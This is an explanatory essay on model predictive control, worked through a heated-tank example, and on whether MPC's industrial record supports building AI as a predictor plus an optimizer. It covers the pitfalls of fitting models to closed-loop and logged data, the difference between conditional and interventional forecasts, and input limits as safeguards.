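# Model predictive control as a precedent for AI systems that optimize over a predictor's forecasts

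## What model predictive control is and why AI researchers cite it

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer forecasts how a system will respond to different sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the best forecast. The computer carries out only the first action in that sequence, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Engineers developed MPC in the 1970s for oil refineries and power plants. It has since spread to chemical works, paper machines, cars and robots.

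Control engineers call whatever they want to control the plant, such as a distillation column, a building, or a patient's blood glucose. Inputs are the quantities the controller sets directly, such as a valve position, and outputs are the measured quantities it is meant to influence, such as a temperature. The prediction model is the set of equations, or now sometimes a neural network, that forecasts the outputs from the plant's current state and the planned inputs.

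Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, propose building general AI on the same design as model predictive control (MPC), and MPC's long industrial record is cited as evidence that such systems can be safe. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what industrial MPC systems do.

### The loop, on a heated tank

Picture a tank of liquid with an electric heater. Let $x$ be the liquid's temperature in degrees above its surroundings and $u$ the heater's power in kilowatts. From one control step to the next the temperature follows

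$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9x + 0.5u$$

so the tank keeps nine tenths of its excess heat and gains half a degree for each kilowatt. The heater can run anywhere from 0 to 10 kW. The operators want 38 degrees, and the temperature must not pass 40. At the moment it stands at 20.

The controller first takes measurements. Here it reads one thermometer, while in a refinery it reads hundreds of instruments, each of which also reports whether it is working. The controller also checks whether any valve is already fully open or fully closed, because it can move such a valve in only one direction.

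Next the controller estimates the state, which is the set of numbers the model needs to make its forecasts. For the tank, the temperature is the whole state. A distillation column has many internal quantities that no sensor measures, so the controller has to infer them. Most of the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell (2003) reviewed in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* used a shortcut. They subtracted the last forecast from the new measurement and added the difference to every later forecast. If the model had forecast 23 degrees and the thermometer showed 22.6, the controller would lower all its later forecasts by 0.4. Qin and Badgwell thought this was the weakest part of industrial practice, since better estimation methods had existed since 1960. The shortcut does, however, use measurements from the real plant to correct the forecasts.

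The controller then forecasts and optimizes, which in practice happen together. Suppose it looks three steps ahead. The plan "5 kW, 5 kW, 5 kW" gives forecasts of 20.5, 20.95 and about 21.4 degrees. The plan "10 kW, 10 kW, 10 kW" gives 23, 25.7 and 28.13. Both stay within the limits, but the second comes closer to 38 at every step. No other plan within the heater's range does better, so the optimizer returns the second plan.

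The controller now applies the first 10 and discards the other two. A step later it measures, estimates and solves again, over a three-step window shifted forward by one. Engineers call this the receding horizon. If someone has poured cold liquid into the tank in the meantime, the new plan starts from the colder temperature.

If nothing disturbs the tank, the heater runs at full power for eight steps and brings the temperature to 37.1. The ninth calculation then returns about 9.2 kW, just enough to reach 38, and every later one returns 7.6 kW, which replaces the heat that the tank loses. This pattern follows from the forecast and the target, without anyone having programmed the heater to start at full power and then ease off.

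### The same thing in symbols

At each step the controller solves an optimization problem. A standard form, somewhat simpler than the general one that Qin and Badgwell give, is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\; \sum_{j=1}^{N} q\,(y_j - r)^2 \;+\; \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} s\,(u_j - u_{j-1})^2$$

subject to

$$x_{j+1} = f(x_j, u_j), \qquad y_j = g(x_j)$$

$$u_{\min} \le u_j \le u_{\max}, \qquad y_{\min} \le y_j \le y_{\max}$$

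The subscript $j$ counts steps into the future, with 0 for the present. The prediction horizon $N$ is the number of forecast steps the optimizer takes into account. The $u_j$ are the planned inputs, which the optimizer chooses, and $u_{-1}$ is the input already in effect. The $x_j$ are the forecast states, starting from the estimate $x_0$, and the $y_j$ are the forecast outputs. The functions $f$ and $g$ make up the prediction model, where $f$ advances the state by one step and $g$ computes the outputs from the state.

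The first line is the objective, the score that the optimizer minimizes. Its first sum penalizes distance from the target $r$. Its second penalizes abrupt changes of input, which wear out equipment and can upset a plant whose model is slightly wrong. An engineer picks the weights $q$ and $s$, which set the relative importance of the two penalties. The last line limits $u$ to what the valves and heaters can do and $y$ to the range where the plant is supposed to stay.

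For the tank, $N = 3$, $r = 38$, $q = 1$ and $s = 0$. The output $y$ is the temperature, which may not exceed 40, and the input $u$ ranges from 0 to 10. The plan of three tens scores $15^2 + 12.3^2 + 9.87^2$, or about 474, while the plan of three fives scores about 874.

Many commercial controllers also forecast over a longer period than they plan for, holding the input constant after the last planned move. Many penalize breaking an output limit instead of forbidding it (a soft constraint), and some add a terminal cost, a term that stands in for everything after the horizon. When the model is linear and the penalties are squared, as here, the score is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that standard software finds reliably. With a nonlinear model, this is no longer guaranteed.

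Qin and Badgwell list these controllers' goals in order of importance, a ranking that the weights obscure. The first goal is to keep inputs and outputs within their limits. The next three are to drive the outputs to their best values, drive the inputs to theirs, and avoid excessive movement. The last is to control as much of the plant as possible when sensors or valves fail. Expressing all of these goals in one formula requires approximations, and vendors disagreed about which to make.

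### From textbook aside to refinery

The idea behind model predictive control predates its use in industry, though it had little effect at first. The engineer A. I. Propoi described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963. In 1967, E. B. Lee and L. Markus described the whole loop in a few sentences of a textbook on optimal control. The controller measures the state, computes a plan very quickly, uses the first portion of it, and then measures again.

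Academic control theorists at the time favoured the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. It has elegant stability properties and did well in aerospace, where engineers can write down accurate equations of motion. It had little impact on refineries, partly because LQG theory generally left out operating limits, which are most of what a refinery operator has to think about. Each processing unit is also different, and its behaviour changes as catalysts age, so deriving its equations from physics was rarely worthwhile. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered even more, because plant engineers of the day either didn't know the theory or thought it impractical.

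So industry built its own method. Engineers at Shell Oil first used dynamic matrix control in 1973, and Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker presented it publicly in 1979. In France, Jacques Richalet and colleagues described a similar system in 1976, with software named IDCOM, for "identification and command". They had tried it on a refinery fractionator, a power-plant steam generator and a PVC plant. Both groups built simple linear response models by disturbing the plant and recording what happened. Shell's version handled limits on inputs and outputs in a somewhat ad hoc way until 1983, when its engineers rewrote the optimization to include them explicitly, as in the formula above.

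Engineers deployed MPC without first proving it safe, so the precedent it offers is engineering experience accumulated plant by plant. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, remark that MPC came out of industrial practice, unlike the theories that academics prize most. At the turn of the century, Qin and Badgwell found that none of the commercial products made full use of the stability theory academics had developed by then. Engineers relied on simulation before switching a controller on, but Qin and Badgwell point out that no amount of simulation can cover every combination of active limits.

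### How much of it there is

Qin and Badgwell's survey counted more than 4,600 applications as of 1999, over twice the total in their survey about five years earlier. Refining made up 67% of the applications that vendors classified. The largest controller, in an olefins plant, handled 603 outputs with 283 inputs. Only 93 of the applications, about one in fifty, used nonlinear models.

The totals are only a rough guide. Vendors decided for themselves what counted as one application, so a controller for an entire chemical plant counted once, and an engine controller installed in thousands of vehicles might also count once. The totals omit the many installations that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont did themselves under licence. The vendors also supplied the numbers, and Badgwell had moved from Rice University to one of those vendors, Aspen Technology, by the time the paper came out.

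Nobody seems to have repeated the count on that scale. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026), a review of a century of control and robotics, states that MPC runs refineries and chemical plants, but still cites the 2003 survey for this. The closest thing to a recent measurement is an opinion poll. In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its members which control technologies had made a high impact in practice, and 66 of 77 replied. Samad and colleagues report that 62% said MPC had, and 85% expected it to have a high impact in future. In IFAC's own account of the poll (2019), 11% saw low or no impact so far. For comparison, 91% gave the top rating to the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the field's standard controller, which does no planning and sets one input from one output's present error, accumulated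 error and the error's rate of change.

These are the views of people who joined a committee to promote industrial control, so they probably lean towards enthusiasm. The process-control specialist Sigurd Skogestad is less enthusiastic in his lecture slides *Supervisory control*. He agrees that MPC is used in refining and petrochemicals, but says it is much less common in general than people expected when it took off around 1990, and that manual control is still common.

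MPC's speed has changed more clearly than its market share. Early controllers were used on slow processes because computers were slow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, describes robots that solve the optimization tens or hundreds of times a second, and *Teaching MPC* (2021) cites reports of controllers that run at megahertz rates. Aviation has been more cautious, and Samad and colleagues note that commercial aircraft still used PID loops, partly because certifying anything newer takes so long.

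"Fifty years of running industrial plants" is therefore fair for refineries and petrochemical plants, but it would be an exaggeration for industry as a whole.

### Why companies pay for it, and who sets the target

A process unit usually makes the most money when it runs at a limit, such as the highest temperature the steel can withstand or the lowest purity the customer will accept. Temperatures and purities fluctuate, so operators keep a margin between them and these limits.

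Suppose the tank's product is worth more the hotter it gets. Under a crude controller the temperature varies by five degrees either way, so the operators have to aim for 35 to stay below 40. A better controller reduces the variation to two degrees, which earns money only when the operators raise the target to 38. Richalet and colleagues made this argument in the 1970s, and Qin and Badgwell call it the basic economic motive for MPC. The early gains were modest. MPC earned $150,000 a year at the refinery fractionator, mostly by drawing off more of the light product, and saved $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at the PVC plant. In 2015 Badgwell and Qin, in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, put the worldwide benefit at billions of dollars a year.

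Companies buy MPC so that they can run closer to the limits, and its record comes from plants that have deliberately reduced their margin. This matters to anyone who cites MPC as a model of caution.

The target comes from outside the MPC controller. In a modern refinery, MPC is one layer of a stack, which Badgwell and Qin describe roughly as follows.

| Level | What runs there | How often | What it decides |
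|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Planning and scheduling | Daily | Operating targets for the whole plant |
| 2 | Real-time economic optimizer | Hourly | Best steady temperatures and feed rates for a group of units |
| 1 | MPC | Once a minute | How to move one unit to those targets within its limits |
| 0 | PID controllers | Several times a second | The position of each valve |

Each level has its own model of the plant, and someone has to keep the models consistent. In the tank example, level 2 would send down the target of 38, and the MPC controller would send the instruction "10 kW" to a simple loop at level 0 that holds the heater at that power. Most MPC products also run their own small target calculation at every step, in case a disturbance has put the target from the level above out of reach.

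Most real control stacks don't match the textbook version. Skogestad's slides describe the real-time optimizer as rarely used and show an operator as the alternative. So in many plants, a person enters the target that the MPC controller tracks.

### The predictor, the optimizer and the question for AI

The tank's equation, $0.9x + 0.5u$, includes neither the 38-degree target nor the 40-degree limit. Given a plan to hold the heater at 10 kW indefinitely, it forecasts that the temperature will climb towards 50 degrees and pass the limit on the eleventh step. It computes this forecast the same way as one for a plan that stays within the limit. An engineer who wanted 25 degrees would change one number in the objective and leave the equation alone. The model has no goal, because people specify the goal in the objective and the limits, which the optimizer then uses to choose the heater's settings.

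A predictor-plus-optimizer system chooses actions by searching for those whose forecast results score best. An MPC controller fits this definition, but a PID loop does not, because it reacts to errors without forecasting. The definition applies regardless of how good the forecasts are, what they cover or how wide the search is. It would therefore include the tank controller as well as an AI system that consulted a general predictor, meaning a model trained to forecast almost anything, including people and institutions, and then searched for the plan with the best forecast.

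That shared structure makes the precedent attractive. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns goals that arise inside a trained network, which nobody wrote and nobody can easily read. In MPC, the goal is a formula that an engineer can inspect and edit, and the predictive model, which contains all the knowledge, has no goals. The hope is that if general AI could keep that separation, it might share some of MPC's good behaviour.

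Separating the model from the optimizer does not make the combined system harmless, though. Once someone connects the tank's equation to an optimizer and a heater, the system keeps driving the tank toward 38 degrees, and it would do the same for 60 if someone typed in 60 and removed the limit. The heater would then stay at full power indefinitely, because 10 kW cannot heat the tank past 50. The case for the combination rests on its record under particular conditions: models that were nearly all linear and fitted to one unit, a fixed list of inputs with known ranges, and targets set from outside. An AI system of the kind proposed would keep the loop but change most of those conditions, and it is unclear how much of MPC's safety comes from the loop and how much from the conditions.

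## Where the controller's predictions come from

The tank's equation came with the 0.9 and the 0.5 already filled in. For a real plant, someone has to find the numbers, a job control engineers call system identification. Jørgensen and Lee, in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, put it at as much as 80 to 90% of the cost and time of designing a control system.

Engineers first list the inputs, outputs and measured disturbances that the model will cover, and the model leaves out everything else. A disturbance, such as the temperature of the incoming feed, affects the outputs, but the controller cannot set it.

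### The plant test

Next the engineers deliberately disturb the plant. On the tank, they would hold the heater at 5 kW until the temperature settled at 25 degrees, then switch it to 6 kW and leave it there. The thermometer would read 25.5 one step later, then 25.95, then about 26.36, and would gradually approach 30. The first rise is half a degree, which gives the 0.5. Each later rise is nine tenths of the one before, which gives the 0.9.

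Instruments are noisy and plants drift, so moving an input once isn't enough. In the routine that Qin and Badgwell describe, engineers first run a pre-test. They move every input, adjust the instruments and the low-level PID loops, and learn how long each output takes to settle. The formal test then runs day and night for 5 to 15 days, with engineers watching. They step each input 8 to 15 times, far enough for the response to be at least six times as large as the noise. Most software packages move only one or a few inputs at a time and hold the others fixed. Some move several at once in unrelated patterns. Nobody may retune the PID loops during the test. Operators may step in to avoid a critical situation, but they may not make synchronized or correlated moves.

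Suppose a cautious operator opens a cold-water valve every time the heater is turned up. The temperature then hardly rises, so a model fitted to this data underestimates the heater's effect. Its forecasts are accurate as long as the operator keeps doing this, but they fail once a controller turns up the heater without opening the valve.

Ordinary plant records show what tends to be happening when the heater is at 6 kW, which may be quite different from what happens when someone sets it to 6 kW. To measure the effect of setting it, engineers change the inputs on a schedule unrelated to what the plant is doing, so that nothing else changes systematically with the heater. Medical researchers assign drugs at random for the same reason.

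Jørgensen and Lee attribute the habit of moving one input at a time in these tests to fear of unpredictable effects on the process. They cite several studies in which an accurate model of each input's separate effect was still inadequate for controlling all the outputs together.

Engineers can also derive a model from physics by writing equations for the mass and energy that enter and leave the plant. Qin and Badgwell call these first-principles models, and one commercial product used 10 to 100 such equations in a typical application. These models cost more to build, but they forecast well over a much wider range of conditions because energy balances still hold under conditions nobody has tested. They also describe the effect of an input directly. A kilowatt of heat warms the liquid regardless of who turned on the heater or why. In practice, most models combine physics with test data. Engineers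 use test data to estimate the heat-transfer coefficients in a physical model, and they may fix the sign of an effect in a fitted model when physics already determines it.

### Records from a plant under control

Most plants already store years of readings, and fitting the model to them would avoid an inconvenient plant test. However, most of these readings were recorded in a closed loop, meaning that an existing controller was choosing the inputs in response to the outputs.

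Suppose a simple controller has been running the tank, giving it 2 kW for every degree below 38. While the heater is within its range, its power is always $u = 76 - 2x$. Now compare two models:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9x + 0.5u \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\text{next}} = 76 - 1.1x - 0.5u$$

The first model is the true one. In the second, the heater cools the tank. Yet at 34 degrees, where the controller gives 8 kW, both models forecast 34.6 degrees, and at 35 degrees and 6 kW, both forecast 34.5. Their forecasts match for every combination of temperature and power this controller can produce, so no amount of data from its operation can distinguish them. Departing from the controller's rule would reveal the difference. At 34 degrees with the heater off, the first model forecasts 30.6 degrees and the second 38.6.

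An optimizer constantly departs from the old rule because it is designed to find better inputs than the old controller's. Correcting the forecasts with new measurements would not fix the problem, because they would still have the wrong sign for the heater's effect.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström generalized this example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976). They noted that knowing the controller's formula doesn't help identify the plant, but that switching between two controller settings is enough to identify it.

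*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a version of this problem at a metal producer. In the company's continuous caster, a gate valve lets molten metal into a mould, and the level in the mould has to stay steady. The company fitted a model to data from normal operation and used it to design a new controller, which performed very poorly. The designers needed a model of how the level responded to the valve, but the fitted model was strongly biased towards the inverse of the old controller, so it described how the valve responded to the level. A second experiment added deliberate test signals to the valve command. The analysts kept only the response at the test frequencies, discarding most of the data, and obtained a model very close to the theoretical one.

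Closed-loop records can still be used, and Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) puts the main methods for doing so into one framework. The direct method ignores the controller and fits the outputs to the inputs. According to Enqvist's Linköping University lecture course, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, this works provided the data are informative, for instance because someone kept changing the target, and the model is flexible enough to describe the random disturbances as well as the plant. The indirect method measures how the output responds to changes in the target, then uses the controller's known formula to work back to the plant. Any mismatch between that formula and what the controller actually did, for instance because a valve had reached its limit, makes the result wrong. A joint method treats both input and output as responses to the target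 and compares the two.

The condition about disturbances is demanding. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) give students 10,000 closed-loop measurements and the correct form of equation for the plant. The fitted model is still very different from the true system unless students also model the noise, in which case it is very close. Students can check this because they are given the true system, which a plant engineer doesn't have. Jørgensen and Lee doubted that people in industry were always aware of the problem.

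### Watching the operators and setting the valve

The same trap exists when people make the decisions. Consider a reactor that runs in batches, half of which run hot and half calm. Operators can tell which is which, and they add cooling to 90% of the hot batches and 10% of the calm ones. Cooling halves the risk of overheating in both kinds. Over 1,000 batches the records would look like this:

| Kind of batch | Batches | Overheated | Rate |
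|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, cooled | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| Hot, not cooled | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Calm, cooled | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Calm, not cooled | 450 | 18 | 4% |

Now suppose the logbook doesn't record whether each batch was hot or calm. It shows that 181 of 500 cooled batches overheated (36.2%), compared with 58 of 500 uncooled batches (11.6%). A predictor fitted to the logbook will reproduce these figures, and they are correct forecasts for someone watching the operators work. When an operator adds cooling, the batch is probably a hot one and so more likely to overheat.

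They are the wrong figures for someone deciding whether to add cooling. A controller that cools every batch, hot or calm, gets 21% overheating, and one that cools none gets 42%. Statisticians write the first kind of forecast, the conditional one, with a bar. They write the second kind, the interventional one, with the "do" notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$P(\text{overheat} \mid \text{cooling}) = 0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.362$$

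$$P(\text{overheat} \mid do(\text{cooling})) = 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.21$$

The two predictions differ only in how much weight they give to hot batches. A prediction based on the batches that operators chose to cool gives them a weight of nine tenths, because that is their share of those batches. If you set the valve yourself, the right weight is one half, because half of all batches are hot and your setting doesn't change which ones are.

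An optimizer that works from the logbook compares overheating rates of 36.2% with cooling and 11.6% without, so it turns the cooling off. Overheating then rises from 23.9%, the operators' overall rate, to 42%. This happens even though the model passed every accuracy test on the records and the optimizer calculated correctly. A plant test would have prevented the mistake. If the engineers had tossed a coin to decide whether to cool each batch, the logbook would have shown overheating rates of about 21% with cooling and 42% without, even with no entry for hot or calm.

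### When the two forecasts agree

The problem goes away if the predictor has the information the operators had. Once the ordinary records include a column for hot or calm, they show 40% against 80% in hot batches and 2% against 4% in calm ones. These are the true effects of cooling, found without an experiment. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states that, in general, conditional and interventional forecasts are the same when a model has the full state and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. A generic model can then learn the right forecasts from logged data, provided the data cover the relevant actions and states.

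Coverage can fail even when the predictor's inputs are complete, because careful operators leave few records of what happens without their precautions. If the operators had cooled every hot batch, the table would have no second row, and the 80% would be a guess.

Recording roughly what the operators saw may not be enough either. Suppose the logbook includes readings from a cheap sensor that classifies four batches in five correctly. Among the batches it marks as hot, the records show about 39% overheating with cooling and 27% without, so turning the cooling off still looks better. In fact, cooling reduces overheating in those batches from about 65% to 32%. Experienced operators also go by smells, noises and what the last shift told them, and much of that is never recorded.

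Collecting more records of the same kind makes the wrong figures more precise without correcting them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues make this point in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) about systems that learn to act from recordings of an expert. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would not solve the problem, because a hidden factor influenced the expert's choices throughout.

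Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record, but not told where the prize was, learns that opening a box always leads to a prize, which is accurate for the expert. If the model picks a box itself at random, it still forecasts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The calculation has treated the model's own choice as evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They distinguish it from confounding in the data, the logbook's problem, in which a hidden common cause affects both action and outcome. In both cases, a conditional forecast has replaced an interventional one.

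Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as set from outside, so that they carry no information about hidden causes. They remark that control engineers already do this. In the tank's equation, $u$ is an input, and the model assigns it no probability. This keeps a controller from treating its own actions as evidence about hidden causes. It doesn't correct a model fitted to bad data, because the equation in which the heater cools the tank also has $u$ as an input.

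### Do learned predictors know the effects of actions?

The distinction matters for the AI proposals. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss world models, which are prediction models, usually neural networks, learned from data such as video. LeCun describes a world model as "a causal model: state, action, next state". An optimizer could use such a model to work out which interventions lead to a desired result. LeCun's examples include treating patients and controlling industrial processes.

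Whether such a model is causal depends on its training data as well as its form. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) favours world models, partly because they take the action as an explicit input, but concedes that one trained only on passive observation may still learn spurious correlations. This could easily happen in medicine, where doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, much as the operators cooled the hot batches, and the chart doesn't always record why.

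*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that logged data reveal the effects of actions in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot setups, where the log records all the information the robot's controller had. The data may not reveal these effects for world models trained on video of people, because software has to infer the actions from the footage, which leaves out much of what the person knew. Video is also the cheapest data to collect in bulk, so the largest training sets are likely to be the least reliable guide to the effects of actions.

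Experiments so far suggest that training on interventions, not just observations, makes a real difference, and that good forecasting can hide it. *DoTime* (2026) compares two models of identical capacity on synthetic time series, one trained on data that included interventions and the other only on observations. The typical size of their errors was similar. But when a third variable influenced both action and outcome, the observational model got the direction of the effect right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

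Large language models have a somewhat different weakness, in that they are much worse at forecasting the size of an effect than its direction. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on saved games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The experimenters edited a saved game, for example by changing a civilization's treasury, and ran it forward alongside an unedited copy. The models read a report of the game so far and forecast what the edit would change. Most got the direction right more often than chance. Size was scored on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1 and "no effect" gets 0, and nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting.

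Most of these models would have been more accurate if they had forecast no effect. Chance events in the game cannot explain their negative scores, because a forecast of "no effect" scores 0 however noisy the game is. The models overreacted, shifting their forecasts as much for placebo edits, which change nothing that matters, as for real ones. Models that forecast the unedited game well were not consistently good at forecasting the effects of edits. A strategy game is very different from a refinery, but the result matters for any optimizer that ranks plans by forecast effect, because a useless action with an exaggerated effect can rank first. Some of the weakness looks fixable, since giving one model study notes raised its score by 0.24.

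Developers of world models have begun to use the logic of the plant test. *Do-JEPA* (2026) works with models of the kind LeCun advocates, which forecast an abstract summary of a scene rather than its pixels. The method runs a simulator forward twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trains the model to predict the difference. This cut the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% compared with a control model trained on the same data. Training from scratch this way made ordinary forecasts less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses similar pairs of robot runs, with the same starting point and different actions. Both methods require setting up the same situation twice, which is easy in a simulator and feasible on a workbench but impossible with a company or a patient.

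### Outside the range of the data

Even a properly tested model is reliable only near the conditions of the test. If engineers moved the tank's heater between 4 and 7 kW, the data are a poor guide to what happens at 10 kW, where the liquid might boil. Qin and Badgwell warn that models fitted purely to test data generally can't forecast accurately beyond the range of that data. Neural networks are a particular worry because, in the type common at the time, the forecast goes flat outside the training range, so further changes of input appear to have no effect. An optimizer relying on such a forecast could move a valve a long way because the predicted effect is zero.

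Aspen Target, a commercial controller in the survey, made its predictions with a simple linear model plus a neural network that supplied the curvature the linear model missed. While running, the controller also computed a model confidence index. When the index indicated that the network's forecast was unreliable, the controller gradually turned the network off and relied on the linear model alone. The linear model could also be wrong in those conditions, but it at least kept a steady, known relation between input and output.

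Pavilion's designers trained Process Perfecter's neural network on historical records to learn where the plant settles, and used deliberate pulse tests only to learn how it moves from one state to another. Relying on historical records brings back some of their risk, so the designers took a different precaution and limited how strongly, and in which direction, each input could affect each output. Such a limit would have ruled out a model in which the heater cools the tank, because engineers know that a heater warms it. When a general predictor is asked about a new policy or a business plan, there is often no agreed direction of effect to impose.

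A confidence index would not replace that knowledge. It measures how far a situation lies from the training data, and the reactor's logbook has 500 batches with cooling and 500 without, so turning the cooling off would be well within the range of that data.

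## Limits on what the controller may do

A wrong model does less harm when the controller has little room to act on it, so engineers limit the inputs. The tank's heater already has a range of 0 to 10 kW. The engineers might add a rate limit that prevents the power from changing by more than 1 kW per step.

The equipment sets many of these limits. Seborg and colleagues' textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (2011) gives the example of a flow, which cannot fall below zero or exceed what the pump, valve and pipes can carry. A large valve also takes time to move, which limits how fast the flow can change. Engineers choose the other limits, usually, according to Qin and Badgwell, to keep the low-level PID loops in a range where they work and to prevent violent movement in any single step. Limits chosen for these reasons need not make every permitted sequence of moves safe.

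An operator can take an input away from the controller by switching that valve's own loop to manual. Operators can also loosen the limits, which Qin and Badgwell mention as one option when the controller can't find a workable target.

### Why input limits hold when the model is wrong

Enforcing an input limit takes one comparison. If the planned power is too high, the software sends the maximum, and if it is too low, the software sends the minimum:

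$$u_{\text{sent}} = \min\big(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\ u_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

Clipping replaces a heater input above the maximum with the maximum, and one below the minimum with the minimum. A rate limit works the same way, with the previous input plus or minus 1 kW as the bounds. Neither calculation uses a forecast. Some input always satisfies both limits, because keeping the heater at its current power breaks neither.

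The faulty model from the plant records predicts that the heater cools the tank. With the tank at 34 degrees and a target of 38, a controller using that model would turn the heater down to 1.2 kW, and the tank would cool to 31.2 degrees. The controller should turn the heater up instead, but 1.2 kW is still within the heater's limits of 0 to 10 kW. A limit on the tank's temperature is weaker, because the optimizer can only check it against the forecast.

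Every commercial product in Qin and Badgwell's survey let engineers set a hard maximum and minimum for each input and a hard limit on its rate of change. PFC, made by the French company Adersa, computed its plan without these limits and then clipped the result to fit them. DMC-plus, the descendant of Shell's method, set an offending input to its limit, removed it from the problem and recalculated the others. Neither shortcut finds the best plan, and Qin and Badgwell say the loss of performance is hard to predict, though usually acceptable.

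A controller that ignores input limits when planning can perform almost as well as one that accounts for them. Seborg and colleagues compared the two on a simulated distillation column with two inputs. When the controller that ignored the limits chose an input beyond them, the simulation cut it off at the limit. The results were very similar because the inputs were at their limits much of the time in both cases. Seborg and colleagues expect planning with the limits to help more on larger problems, such as one with ten inputs.

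This is the strongest guarantee MPC offers, but it covers only the command. Someone still has to enter the right limit, the software has to apply it, and the equipment has to follow the command. A heater that physically cannot exceed 10 kW requires less trust than a 10 kW limit in a configuration file.

### Penalties on large moves

The objective's penalty on changes of input, weighted by $s$, reduces wear on the valves and also lets the controller tolerate a larger error in its model.

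Suppose the real heater is three times as strong as the modeled one, so each kilowatt adds 1.5 degrees per step instead of 0.5. The tank is steady at 37 degrees and the target is 38. The controller forecasts one step ahead, corrects its forecasts with the latest error, and has only the 0 to 10 kW limit. The table compares it with a controller that has a move penalty of $s = 0.75$ and one that has a rate limit of 1 kW per step.

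| Step | No penalty | Move penalty | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 38.1 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 44.9 | 38.0 | 38.4 |

Without a penalty, the controller adds 2 kW to raise the temperature one degree, and it rises three. The controller then overcorrects, switching the heater off and then back on at full power, and the temperature passes 40 degrees even though the heater never leaves its permitted range. With the penalty, the controller first adds only half a kilowatt. The temperature still rises three times as much as forecast, but the next measurement arrives before the error has done much harm, and the temperature settles. The rate limit keeps the swings small but doesn't stop them.

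The penalty worsens performance when the model is good. When Seborg and colleagues raised the penalty weight a hundredfold in the distillation simulation, the inputs became smoother, but the accumulated error rose from 34.5 to 54.6 in the bottom product and from 11.9 to 28.9 in the top product. Both errors were then larger than those under a pair of simple controllers that did no planning.

Four of the products in the survey, including PFC, did not penalize moves directly. PFC and two of the others could aim for a path that led gradually from the present value to the target. Qin and Badgwell note that a slower path lets the controller tolerate a larger model error.

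However, a penalty discourages large moves without capping them. At $s = 0.75$, the one-step controller moves the heater by half a kilowatt for every degree of forecast error. If a bad model forecast a shortfall of 20 degrees, the controller would still move the heater by 10 kW. A large enough forecast benefit will outweigh any penalty, even when the model's forecast is wrong.

### One step, and the list of inputs

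The maximum and the rate limit bound the damage from a single step. A bad decision, whatever its cause, can add only as much heat to the tank as 10 kW supplies in one step. The controller or an operator may then detect the error from the next measurement.

The other protection is the list of inputs, which is easy to overlook because it isn't written as a limit. The tank's controller can change the heater's power, but it cannot open the drain, order more feed or alter the thermometer, because the optimization problem contains no variables for those actions. A better optimizer would find better heater settings, but those actions would still be unavailable to it.

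Seborg and colleagues write that a typical controller has no more than 20 inputs, and warn that adding one late in the design requires more plant tests. Adding an output is easier, provided someone recorded it during the original tests. So every input the controller uses has normally gone through a plant test.

The list of inputs the controller may adjust can get shorter while the plant is running. If an operator puts a loop in manual, the controller treats that input as a disturbance. The controller can regain the input later, but it never gains one that the engineers left out. An AI system that acts by writing text or code has no comparably short list of possible actions.

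### A bad result from permitted moves

A series of moves can obey the input limits and still break the temperature limit. Suppose the tank is back to normal, at 38 degrees with the heater at 7.6 kW. A controller with a bad model could raise the power to 8.6 kW, then 9.6, then 10. Each move respects the heater's maximum power and its rate limit, but the temperature rises to 38.5 degrees, then 39.45, then 40.5, which is over its limit.

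The engineers could prevent this by lowering the heater's maximum power. At a constant 8 kW the tank levels off at 40 degrees, so with an 8 kW maximum no sequence of heater settings could take it from below 40 degrees to above 40. But heating the tank from 20 to 38 degrees would take 22 steps instead of 9, and the heater would have little spare power if someone poured in cold liquid.

The 8 kW figure also comes from the tank's equation. If the heater were really three times as strong as the equation assumes, the limit would still hold the power to 8 kW, but a constant 8 kW would take the tank far past 40, so the engineers' calculation that 8 kW is safe would be wrong. Engineers need a model of the plant to guarantee the result, even if the controller never uses that model, though not to limit the input.

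### Insulin: an action that cannot be taken back

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little leads more slowly to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Many patients wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. An automated insulin delivery system connects the two with a control algorithm, which in some systems is MPC.

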